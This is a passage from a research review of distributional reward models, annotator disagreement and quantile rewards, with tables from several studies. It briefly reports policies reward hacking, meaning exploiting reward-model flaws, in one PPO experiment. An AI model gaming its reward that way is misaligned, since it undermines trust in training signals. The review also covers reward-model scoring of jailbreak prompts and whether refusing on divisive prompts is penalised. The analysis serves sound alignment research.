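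*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) holds out one of three human annotators at a time, compares 13 language models with that person, and averages the results. In the seven studies where annotators agreed more reliably, the models' average agreement with the held-out person was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. A new human annotator would also agree less often with the held-out person on ambiguous texts. The drop would show that the models did worse than people only if it were larger than the drop in agreement between humans.

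Most of the models were also significantly more sensitive to small changes in the prompt on texts where humans disagreed. This instability is easy to measure, so a developer could use it as a warning that a text may be divisive, and AUROC would be a suitable measure of how well it works. But the instability doesn't measure how many people hold each view. If a model answers "harmful" to half the prompt variants, the developer would still need human judgements to learn whether the true share is 50% or 10%.

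## What comparisons of the model types found

Zhang et al. and Fang et al. each trained several types of reward model on the same preference data and compared their predictions. Zhang et al. found that models that predict a spread were better than single-score models at identifying pairs that divide annotators. In Fang et al., models with anchors usually predicted human votes a little better, but they had also learned from extra labels. Neither paper reports how far the predicted preference shares were from the actual shares among several annotators on new responses.

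### Score gaps on agreed and disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained separate reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, all starting from Llama 3 8B. They tested each model on 500 new pairs from the dataset it was trained on. They began with single-score models.

Bradley-Terry models were compared by the probability they gave to the response they scored higher, which is never below 50%. On MultiPref, training on every vote instead of majority labels lowered the average from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs, where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and from 66% to 58% on pairs that most annotators called a tie. The drops were smaller on HelpSteer2, from 75% to 72% on agreed pairs and from 67% to 63% on ties.

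The regression model trained on HelpSteer2's aggregated ratings had these average gaps:

| Pairs | Average gap between predicted ratings |
|---|---|
| Annotators agree on the better response | 1.57 |
| Strongly diverging preferences | 1.34 |
| All diverging preferences | 1.22 |
| Most annotators call a tie | 0.86 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that single-score models treat diverging pairs much like agreed ones. This slightly overstates the result for this model, whose average score gap for all diverging pairs is about halfway between its gaps for ties and for agreed pairs. But the gap is larger when the disagreement is stronger. In HelpSteer2, 24% of pairs diverge and 15% diverge strongly, so the average gap for the milder disagreements must be only about 1.0. A policy trained on these scores would gain almost as much reward for favoring one side of a strong disagreement as for choosing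 a response that everyone prefers.

Two much larger reward models also clearly favored one response in tied pairs. Both had been trained on parts of HelpSteer2, so Zhang and colleagues tested them only on MultiPref. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model gave its preferred response an average probability of 84% on agreed pairs and 76% on ties. NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model scored the two responses an average of 7.33 points apart on agreed pairs and 3.48 on ties, on its own scale.

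### Accuracy and detection of disagreement

The main comparison reports each model's accuracy in predicting annotators' choices and its AUROC for picking out strongly diverging pairs.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
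| Regression, aggregated ratings | – | – | 66.9% | 0.488 |
| Regression, every rating | – | – | 67.5% | 0.481 |
| Mean and variance, wins only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, graded labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Rating classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The models are about equally accurate, except for the mean-and-variance model trained only on wins. With 500 test pairs, a difference of two percentage points can easily arise by chance, so the classifier's slightly lower accuracy on HelpSteer2 is only weak evidence that using a classifier reduces accuracy.

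The low accuracy of the wins-only model is harder to explain. It ignores ties and the strength of preferences, but so does a Bradley-Terry model, which reached 64.8% on MultiPref when trained on every vote. Fang and colleagues trained a normal model on vote shares with nearly the same loss function, and it was about as accurate as Bradley-Terry on most of their tests. They mention that Evan Frick's 2025 master's thesis at Berkeley also found the two comparable. The loss function therefore probably doesn't explain the low accuracy, but some detail of the training in this experiment may.

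All the distributional models have an AUROC above 0.5, the score for random guessing, and all the single-score models are below it. Both test sets have so few strongly diverging pairs that each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.04. The classifier's lead over the graded mean-and-variance model on HelpSteer2 could therefore be partly due to chance. The classifier could also plausibly be better, since it learns from the ratings of each response, while the other model learns only from the differences between those ratings.

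An AUROC of 0.648 is useful but modest. Suppose the detector's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for strongly diverging pairs and one for all other pairs. If a developer flagged the 10% of HelpSteer2 pairs that the detector ranked most likely to diverge strongly, about 30% of the flagged pairs would do so, twice the rate in the whole dataset. The developer would still miss 80% of the strongly diverging pairs.

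### Why single-score models fall below 0.5

For single-score models, Zhang and colleagues treat a small gap between two responses' scores as a sign of disagreement. This rule would score 0.5 if strongly diverging pairs had the same gaps as all other pairs. Ties probably lower its score, since they have the smallest gaps and are wrongly counted as disagreements.

For example, suppose a strongly diverging pair has a smaller gap than an agreed pair 55% of the time, but a smaller gap than a tie only 35% of the time. If the other pairs are 65% agreed pairs and 35% ties, the AUROC is 0.65 × 0.55 + 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.48. The rule does slightly better than guessing on the agreed pairs, but does badly enough on the ties to bring the overall AUROC below 0.5, the level of guessing.

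None of the six single-score results is far enough below 0.5 to rule out chance. But if the pattern is real, a developer could reverse the rule and treat a large gap as a sign of disagreement, which would turn an AUROC of 0.438 into 0.562. On MultiPref, the lead of the graded mean-and-variance model over the best single-score model would then shrink from 0.157 to 0.053, which chance could easily produce. On HelpSteer2, the best reversed score is 0.519, so the classifier would still lead by 0.129.

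Reversing the rule after seeing the test results makes the single-score models look better than they are. However, Zhang and colleagues tuned the mean-and-variance detector on 500 development pairs, while the single-score rule had nothing to tune. The classifier's result is therefore the stronger evidence that predicting a spread helps find disagreement.

Their comparison also lacks a simple baseline that uses visible features of the two responses. Such a baseline could use only the difference in length and whether one response refuses, since annotators often disagree about both. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) added features of this kind to ten single-score models trained on the Anthropic dataset: response length, signs of refusal, toxicity, and similarity between the prompt and the response. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.84 with these features, while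 no model reached 0.74 without them, so simple features can add information that a reward model has not learned from the text. These figures measure how well a model separates chosen from rejected responses, so they can't be compared with the 0.648 for detecting disagreement.

### What detection leaves untested

Because AUROC depends only on the order of the pairs, these results don't show whether the predicted spreads and shares are accurate. If every standard deviation in the mean-and-variance model were ten times too large, a λ (the detector's weight on the standard deviations) one tenth as large would cancel the error.

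The classifier's detector multiplies the predicted shares of 1s and 5s. If both predictions were double the true shares for every response, the ranking would again stay the same, but a developer who read the outputs as shares of people would think extreme opinions were twice as common as they are.

Zhang and colleagues report only accuracy and AUROC on the 500 test pairs. KL divergence, which both models were trained to minimise, would have been a much more direct test of the predicted shares.

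Zhang and colleagues tried the classifier on WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to real users' prompts. The classifier scored responses from five leading language models, and the researchers averaged the products for each prompt. They then read the 50 prompts with the highest averages, about 5% of the benchmark. Some models complied and others refused on 21 of these prompts, and eight of the 50 were underspecified.

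Those 21 prompts are a high proportion, given that a choice between complying and refusing explained only about 5% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The classifier may be especially sensitive to refusals, or WildBench may contain more prompts that provoke them. Zhang and colleagues give no count for randomly chosen prompts, which would help distinguish these explanations. They also didn't have several people judge the responses, so the exercise shows that the classifier can find prompts likely to cause disputes, but not how many people would take each side.

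### Soft labels, normal scores and anchors

Fang and colleagues trained six reward models on each of their four datasets. Two were Bradley-Terry models, one with soft labels and one with majority labels. The other four were normal models, one without anchors and three with anchors from either Skywork's reward model or one of two DeepSeek judges, Pro and Flash. They repeated the comparison with language models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on all four datasets, and reported results with 8 billion parameters for MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

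The researchers held back part of each dataset to choose which version of each model to keep, but they published no results on the vote shares in that held-out data. All the published tests use two outside benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P. Each pair in RewardBench has a correct answer, so the ideal prediction is always 100% for that answer, and the Brier score rewards confidence in it. PPE-P consists of human preferences, and people can reasonably disagree, so the best prediction is the true share of voters who prefer each response.

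On RewardBench, the anchored models were clearly the most accurate of those trained on MultiPref. With 8 billion parameters, they scored between 80.7% and 83.1%, compared with 78.3% for the normal model without anchors and 72.6% for soft-label Bradley-Terry. The pattern was much weaker with HelpSteer2, where only one of the three anchored models (88.8%) beat the normal model without anchors (88.2%).

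Some of the largest gains are measured against weak baselines. With 1 billion parameters and MultiPref data, the soft-label Bradley-Terry model scored 44.7%, worse than guessing, while the majority-label version scored 58.6%. The anchored models scored between 55.6% and 67.0%, so one of them was less accurate than the majority-label Bradley-Terry model.

### Predicting human votes

The next table gives the Brier scores (lower is better) on PPE-P. Fang and colleagues count only the squared error for one of the two responses, so their scores are half those from the formula in the previous section. A model that always predicts 50% gets 0.250.

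| Reward model | MultiPref, 1B | HelpSteer2, 1B | HelpSteer3, 1B | PersonalLLM, 1B | MultiPref, 8B | HelpSteer2, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 0.248 | 0.241 | 0.276 | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.248 |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.288 | 0.241 | 0.291 | 0.310 | 0.275 | 0.235 |
| Normal, no anchors | 0.246 | 0.263 | 0.275 | 0.260 | 0.233 | 0.247 |
| Normal, Skywork anchors | 0.247 | 0.241 | 0.254 | 0.245 | 0.228 | 0.230 |
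| Normal, DeepSeek Pro anchors | 0.243 | 0.241 | 0.258 | 0.249 | 0.232 | 0.234 |
| Normal, DeepSeek Flash anchors | 0.244 | 0.252 | 0.255 | 0.248 | 0.230 | 0.229 |

Thirteen of these 36 models, including all six that used HelpSteer3 data, did worse than a constant prediction of 50%. They all picked the voter's choice more than half the time, so their rankings contained some information, but their probabilities were too extreme.

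In four of the six columns, the soft-label Bradley-Terry model has a clearly lower (better) Brier score than the majority-label one. With MultiPref and 8 billion parameters, the score falls from 0.275 to 0.234, although accuracy is nearly the same (59.9% and 60.4%). With HelpSteer2, the two models score about the same at 1 billion parameters, and the majority-label model scores better at 8 billion. There is no obvious reason for this reversal, and the tables have no error margins, so it may depend on the particular training run.

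Predicting a variance without anchors added little. The normal model's Brier score is at most 0.003 lower than soft-label Bradley-Terry's in five of the six columns, and 0.022 higher in the other. This makes sense because a Bradley-Terry model can already match any vote share when each prompt has only two responses. The variance may still carry extra information about each response, but predicting votes is a poor way to detect it.

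The anchored models have a lower Brier score than soft-label Bradley-Terry in 16 of 18 comparisons. But the results with 3 billion parameters include a clear exception. After training on MultiPref, soft-label Bradley-Terry predicted PPE-P votes better than the normal model without anchors and the one with Flash anchors on all three measures:

| Reward model, MultiPref, 3B | Accuracy | Brier score | Cross-entropy |
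|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 59.3% | 0.236 | 0.665 |
| Normal, no anchors | 57.7% | 0.242 | 0.680 |
| Normal, DeepSeek Flash anchors | 58.2% | 0.239 | 0.672 |

On RewardBench, the same Flash-anchored model was 8.7 percentage points more accurate than Bradley-Terry at picking the correct answer, though it was slightly worse at predicting human votes. Anchors improved predictions of human votes in most cases but not all, so Fang and colleagues' claim that anchors consistently improve performance is too strong for that task.

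Some of the anchored models' lead comes from less extreme probabilities. The 8-billion-parameter soft-label Bradley-Terry model trained on HelpSteer2 was 60.4% accurate on PPE-P. A model with the same accuracy that always gave its preferred response a 60.4% chance would have a Brier score of 0.239, about halfway between the actual model's 0.248 and the anchored models' scores. A developer could correct some of the overconfidence without changing the rankings by dividing every score gap by a constant chosen on a sample of human votes. A comparison after this correction would show more clearly what the anchors contribute.

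### What the anchors add

The anchored models differ from the others in two ways, because the anchors fix the scale of their means and variances and also supply another model's rating of each response. That other model, Skywork's reward model, scored 93.1% on RewardBench and 66.5% on PPE-P, well above every 8-billion-parameter model in the comparison. The anchors may have helped simply by passing on some of its information about which responses are good.

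A Bradley-Terry model trained with the same anchors would distinguish between these explanations. It could learn whether its single score for a response should be above each threshold, without predicting a variance. If it improved as much as the normal model did, the extra labels would explain the gain. Fang and colleagues did not include such a model, so their results can't show that solving the scale problem improved the predictions.

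Combining human votes with a judge's labels produced a more accurate model than the judge itself. The DeepSeek Flash judge scored 81.7% on RewardBench and 57.6% on PPE-P, while the 8-billion-parameter model trained on its anchors and MultiPref data scored 83.1% and 61.0%. The anchored model also beat the soft-label Bradley-Terry model on both benchmarks. Developers may not need many anchors. With half of them, the 1-billion-parameter anchored models were still more accurate on RewardBench than nearly all the models without anchors.

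### Distributions that still need testing

Li and colleagues compared their three losses only through the policies trained with the resulting reward models, although they could also have tested which loss predicts category shares best. They report no error between predicted and target distributions on new responses, even for their simulated annotators, so their experiments don't directly test their argument that optimal transport makes the predicted shares more accurate.

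Two papers discussed earlier come closer to the missing measurement. Halpern and colleagues tested predicted vote shares on new prompts, but the only trained models they tested were their own ensembles. Ni and colleagues measured errors in predicted shares on HelpSteer2, but for prompted language models instead of reward models.

A direct comparison of vote predictions wouldn't need much new data. Bradley-Terry models, normal models and ensembles all predict a vote share for a pair, and a developer can derive one from a rating classifier by assuming that the two ratings are independent. If two models' predictions typically differ by 10 percentage points, about 500 pairs would be enough to detect a difference of 0.01 in the Brier score that Fang and colleagues use. A developer could also test predicted variances against the individual judgements in HelpSteer2, correcting for the small number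 of annotators.

Testing predictions of harm would require new annotations, with several people answering a separate question about harm for each response. HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings can show whether a model correctly predicts that 20% of people will give a response the lowest rating, but not whether those people find it dangerous or merely useless.

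## Using predicted distributions to train and select responses

Training a policy usually requires one number per response, so a developer with a distributional reward model has to reduce each predicted distribution to a single reward. Li and colleagues use the mean, which discards the spread. Using a lower quantile retains some information about the spread, because responses that a minority would dislike receive lower rewards. Both kinds of reward have done well in experiments, but most of the graders were models, not people.

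### The weighted sum

Li and colleagues multiply each predicted share by its category's reward and add up the results:

reward = p₁r₁ + … + p₆r₆.

They subtract the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, then train the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

A response that everyone finds neutral and harmless gets a reward of 0.5. One that 87.5% of people find helpful and harmless and 12.5% find unhelpful and harmful gets 0.875 × 1 + 0.125 × (−3), which is also 0.5. Training on this mean reward therefore favors neither response, although one person in eight would strongly object to the second. Predicting the share of people who hold each view helps this kind of training only if it estimates the mean more accurately than ordinary regression.

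Li and colleagues use their Theorem 3.4 to argue that maximising this reward produces responses that more of the population favours. But the theorem only restates the reward. As explained earlier, the transport distance to the ideal response is 1 minus the mean, so both responses above are 0.5 away from the ideal.

Squaring the distance of each move would have taken the spread into account. The total squared distance to the ideal would then be (1 − mean)² + variance, which is 0.25 for the neutral response and 2.0 for the divisive one. The theorem fails for this distance. A response that 90% of people find helpful and harmless and 10% find unhelpful and harmful has a higher mean than the neutral response, at 0.6, but its squared distance is also larger, at 1.6.

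Proposition 3.3 is a stronger claim, that a response has a higher reward if a larger percentage of people favour it. The running example contradicts this, because 80% of people would rate its response above the neutral one, but that response has a reward of 0.2 and the neutral one has 0.5. The proof assumes that the more widely accepted response is closer to the ideal, which is what it needs to show. The claim holds when everyone ranks the two responses the same way, a case the paper also discusses.

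The choice of reward can reverse the direction of training. If β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 0.1, training on the mean reward multiplies the odds of the neutral response over the divisive one by e³, or about 20. Training on the reward from a Bradley-Terry model that matched the 80% vote share would instead multiply the odds of the divisive response over the neutral one by about a million. The neutral response has the higher mean only because the worst category's reward is below −1.5.

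### Policies trained on the mean reward

Li and colleagues trained policies from OPT models with 2.7 billion and 6.7 billion parameters and from Llama 2 with 7 billion. The table gives the results for the smaller OPT model. "Vanilla" is the language model with no reward training, "BT-RM" is a policy trained with a Bradley-Terry reward model, and the three "DPRM" policies were trained with distributional reward models that used different losses. The shares for each policy are the distributional reward model's predictions of how people would judge its responses. The last two columns are calculated from the published shares.

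| Policy | Predicted "helpful, harmless" | Predicted harmful, all three categories | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 23.5% | 7.7% | 0.26 |
| Bradley-Terry | 24.2% | 6.7% | 0.24 |
| Distributional, cross-entropy | 28.7% | 3.9% | 0.43 |
| Distributional, "Wasserstein" | 28.0% | 4.5% | 0.40 |
| Distributional, optimal transport | 30.0% | 3.6% | 0.41 |

The optimal transport policy has the largest share of "helpful, harmless" responses, but the cross-entropy policy has a slightly higher mean reward, which is what training maximises. With the other two language models, the optimal transport policy ranks highest on both measures.

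The grader isn't independent, because PPO trained the distributional policies to get high predictions from this kind of reward model. If the reward model overrated polite openings, the policies would learn to write them and their predicted shares would improve, even if people didn't care about polite openings. The Bradley-Terry policy was trained on a different score, so it didn't have this advantage. The table is good evidence that PPO raised the reward, but not that people liked the responses better.

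In a second test, judges picked the best of five responses, one from each policy, so five equally good policies would each win 20% of the time. On prompts similar to the training data, the judge was the commercial language model that had supplied the training targets, again playing personas. It picked the optimal transport policy most often. Li and colleagues then took prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset they hadn't used in training, and added human judges. These are the win rates for Llama 2:

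| Policy | Average over seven simulated judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 14.5% | 13.6% |
| Bradley-Terry | 20.7% | 17.0% |
| Distributional, cross-entropy | 16.7% | 17.8% |
| Distributional, "Wasserstein" | 19.0% | 21.9% |
| Distributional, optimal transport | 29.1% | 29.7% |

The human column is the best evidence in the paper that people prefer these policies' responses. If people had chosen between only the optimal transport and Bradley-Terry policies, and the ratio of wins had stayed the same, the optimal transport policy would have won 64% of the time. But the paper, which Li and colleagues presented at an ICML 2024 workshop, gives only the judges' criteria, not how many judges there were, how the researchers recruited them or how many prompts they judged. With 100 prompts, the margin of error on 29.7% would be about 9 percentage points, and with 1,000 it would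 be about 3.

The results also don't show that predicting a distribution caused the gain. The cross-entropy policy also used a distributional reward model, but human judges picked it about as often as the Bradley-Terry policy, and simulated judges picked it less often. The "Wasserstein" and optimal transport losses may be almost the same calculation, but their policies' human win rates differ by 7.8 points. Chance variation between training runs could explain some of that difference.

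A useful comparison would be a single-score model trained by regression on the mean reward of each simulated target. Both models would then learn from the same commercial language model and supply the same kind of reward. If the distributional model still did better, the likely reason would be that it predicts the shares.

### Lower quantiles

Li and colleagues suggest training policies on the whole distribution in future work. Fang and colleagues test a simpler way to use the spread, a quantile reward:

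reward = μ + Φ⁻¹(q) × σ.

Here Φ⁻¹(q) is the point below which a share q of a standard normal distribution lies. At q = 0.5 the reward is the mean, and at q = 0.1 it is μ − 1.28σ. A tenth of people would give a score below μ − 1.28σ if scores were normally distributed. With a categorical model, a developer can read the quantile from the predicted shares instead of using the formula.

| Response | Mean | 10% quantile from shares | 15% quantile from shares | 10% quantile from normal formula |
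|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone scores it 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 87.5% score it 1, 12.5% score it −3 | 0.5 | −3 | 1 | −1.20 |
| 80% score it 1, 20% score it −3 | 0.2 | −3 | −3 | −1.85 |
| 80% score it −0.6, 20% score it 3.4 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.85 |

Quantiles taken from the shares can jump as q changes. The second response goes from the worst possible score to the best when q rises from 10% to 15%, because 12.5% of people object to it. The normal formula changes smoothly with q, but it gives the last two responses the same score because they have the same mean and standard deviation.

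Fang and colleagues tested quantile rewards with best-of-n selection, in which a policy generates n responses and a reward model selects one. A 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model generated 64 responses to each of 500 prompts. Reward models trained on MultiPref selected the best of up to 64 responses, and UltraRM, a larger reward model with 13 billion parameters, scored the selected responses. Responses selected by the anchored models scored higher than those selected by any model without anchors, and using lower quantiles as the reward gave better results than using higher ones.

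The extra information about quality in the anchor labels is a likely explanation for the first result. The anchors' role in fixing the scale can't explain it, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number multiplies every quantile reward by that number, so the same response still has the highest reward.

Lower quantiles probably help because picking the highest score favours responses that the reward model overrates. If 64 equally good responses had scores that differed only by random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score would be about 2.3 too high on average. Subtracting a multiple of σ counters this if σ is larger for responses whose scores are less reliable. It plausibly is here, since the anchored models' σ partly reflects how hard another model's score is to predict. UltraRM gives each response a single score, so the experiment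 can't show whether lower quantiles select better responses for people whose preferences differ.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) studies a penalty for the reward model's own uncertainty. Policies trained with the penalty had lower risk than policies trained without it, but the benefit shrank when the variance differed less between responses. This is expected, because subtracting the same amount from every response's reward leaves the ranking unchanged.

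In their PPO experiment, Fang and colleagues trained the same small policy on 20,000 samples and again used UltraRM as the grader. Policies trained with anchored reward models performed well throughout training. Those trained with the majority-label Bradley-Terry model or the normal model without anchors quickly got worse, which Fang and colleagues attribute to reward hacking, where a policy exploits flaws in the reward model. These two reward models had done about as well as soft-label Bradley-Terry in best-of-n selection, so best-of-n results alone would not have revealed the problem. Predicting a spread is not enough to prevent reward hacking, since the normal model without anchors also predicts a variance.

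### Jailbreaks

Siththaranjan and colleagues used a very low quantile to guard against jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. They trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness data, its harmlessness data, or both. For each jailbreak prompt, the models scored one safe response and one harmful response that complied with the prompt. The jailbreak rate is the percentage of prompts for which the harmful response got the higher score. Helpfulness accuracy is how often a model agreed with annotators about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

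| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single-score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single-score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, using the mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, using the 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, using the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
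| Categorical, using the 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

A harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt tends to score well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness. A model trained on both kinds of label can therefore predict a wide distribution for it, with a low 1% quantile. Scoring responses by that quantile instead of the mean cut the categorical model's jailbreak rate by more than half without reducing its accuracy. The improvement over the single-score model trained on the same data was smaller, from 25.1% to 13.4%, and accuracy was two points lower. When the distributional models used the mean, they preferred the harmful response more often than the single-score model did.

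A developer could instead train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and combine them, but only if the dataset records which criterion each annotator used. The main advantage of using the quantile is that it doesn't require this record.

These figures come from reward models choosing between two existing responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues expect a chatbot trained with such a model to behave accordingly, but they didn't test one in this experiment. During training, the chatbot could learn to give harmful responses for which the reward model wrongly predicts a narrow distribution. The disagreement in this dataset also comes largely from two sets of instructions, so the result is weak evidence about groups of people with different tastes.

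### Bland answers and minority tastes

Penalising spread favours bland answers. A strange poem that half of readers love and half dislike can score below a forgettable one that nobody minds. Halpern and colleagues note that trained policies already tend to repeat a small set of high-reward responses, and a penalty on spread could easily make this worse.

The penalty can also remove responses that matter a lot to a minority, such as the Pell Grant information in the earlier college-admissions example. Its distribution resembles the last row of the quantile table, where most people are mildly dissatisfied and a fifth are delighted. The normal formula penalises delight as heavily as an equally strong objection. A quantile taken from the shares penalises the response less, but still doesn't reflect how much the minority benefits.

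One defence of the penalty is that the developer can choose its size. *DARC* (2026) selects responses by their mean score minus a multiple of the spread. It treats the multiplier as an adjustable risk budget and sets it using a small held-out sample. A developer can therefore use a weak penalty for poems and a strong one for medical advice, though someone still has to decide which prompts call for caution.

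*DARC* also gives a statistical reason for the penalty, which applies even if disagreement isn't bad in itself. The average of n ratings has a standard error of σ/√n, so a high average is less reliable when people disagree. A response with a σ of 1.6 needs about ten times as many ratings as one with a σ of 0.5 to get an equally precise average. This is a good reason for caution with four annotators, but the penalty should shrink as ratings accumulate rather than stay fixed.

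Penalising only predicted harm avoids much of the problem. With Li and colleagues' six categories, a developer could lower a response's score further according to the total predicted share of the three harmful categories. This extra penalty wouldn't apply to responses that people just find dull or too long, or to those that a minority loves. The method requires a model that predicts harm separately rather than only a single variance.

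Instead of choosing one response for everyone, Halpern and colleagues train a policy on each reward function in their ensemble, then pick one of these policies at random for each request, in proportion to its weight. Over many requests, the responses reflect the variety of the population's tastes. But the random choice ignores who is asking. If 70% of people prefer response A and 30% prefer B, always giving A satisfies 70% of them, while sampling in proportion satisfies 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. People who prefer B sometimes get it, but fewer people are satisfied overall. This may be fair for poems, but it is a poor way to handle dangerous advice, because a policy that suits a reckless tenth of the population would give such advice in a tenth of conversations.

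The shape of the distribution could help a developer choose between these approaches. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that disagreement in two datasets often forms clusters or opposing camps instead of small variations around a mean. The paper's reward model predicted several peaks more often for examples on which raters disagreed more. Two well-separated peaks might be a reason to ask users what they want or to offer both kinds of answer.

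### Disputed prompts in WildBench

Predicted disagreement can also identify benchmark prompts that shouldn't be scored as if they had one right answer. Zhang and colleagues used their rating classifier to pick out 50 WildBench prompts, of which 42% involved a dispute over whether to comply or refuse and 16% were underspecified.

WildBench's judge preferred the complying response in every comply-or-refuse dispute. In six of the underspecified cases, a model asked the user for clarification, and the judge marked that response as the loser in five of them. Zhang and colleagues argue that the benchmark unfairly penalises developers who train a model to refuse whenever anyone might consider an answer unsafe, or to ask for clarification when a request is unclear.

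They found similar leanings in other cases. On underspecified prompts from another dataset, a language-model judge gave an average score of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings and 6.94 to responses that asked for clarification. When human annotators disagreed about which of two refusals was better, the judge favoured refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help 77% of the time, and those that plainly stated an inability to comply 22% of the time.

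Zhang and colleagues recommend that benchmark authors examine the flagged prompts and remove the divisive ones. But nobody measured how people would divide on these prompts, so it is unclear whether the judge was unfair. If 95% would prefer the complying response, a judge that chooses it every time is nearly right. Removing the prompts would also leave the benchmark with fewer tests of when a model should refuse. Collecting several human judgements for each of the 50 prompts would cost little, and the benchmark could then report results on the disputed ones separately.

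Zhang and colleagues also suggest removing disputed pairs from a policy's training data or treating them differently, but they didn't train a policy this way. Their classifier is probably too inaccurate for automatic removal, since by the earlier estimate most of the pairs it flagged would not be strongly diverging. Sending the flagged pairs to more annotators instead would waste some money but wouldn't discard useful training data.
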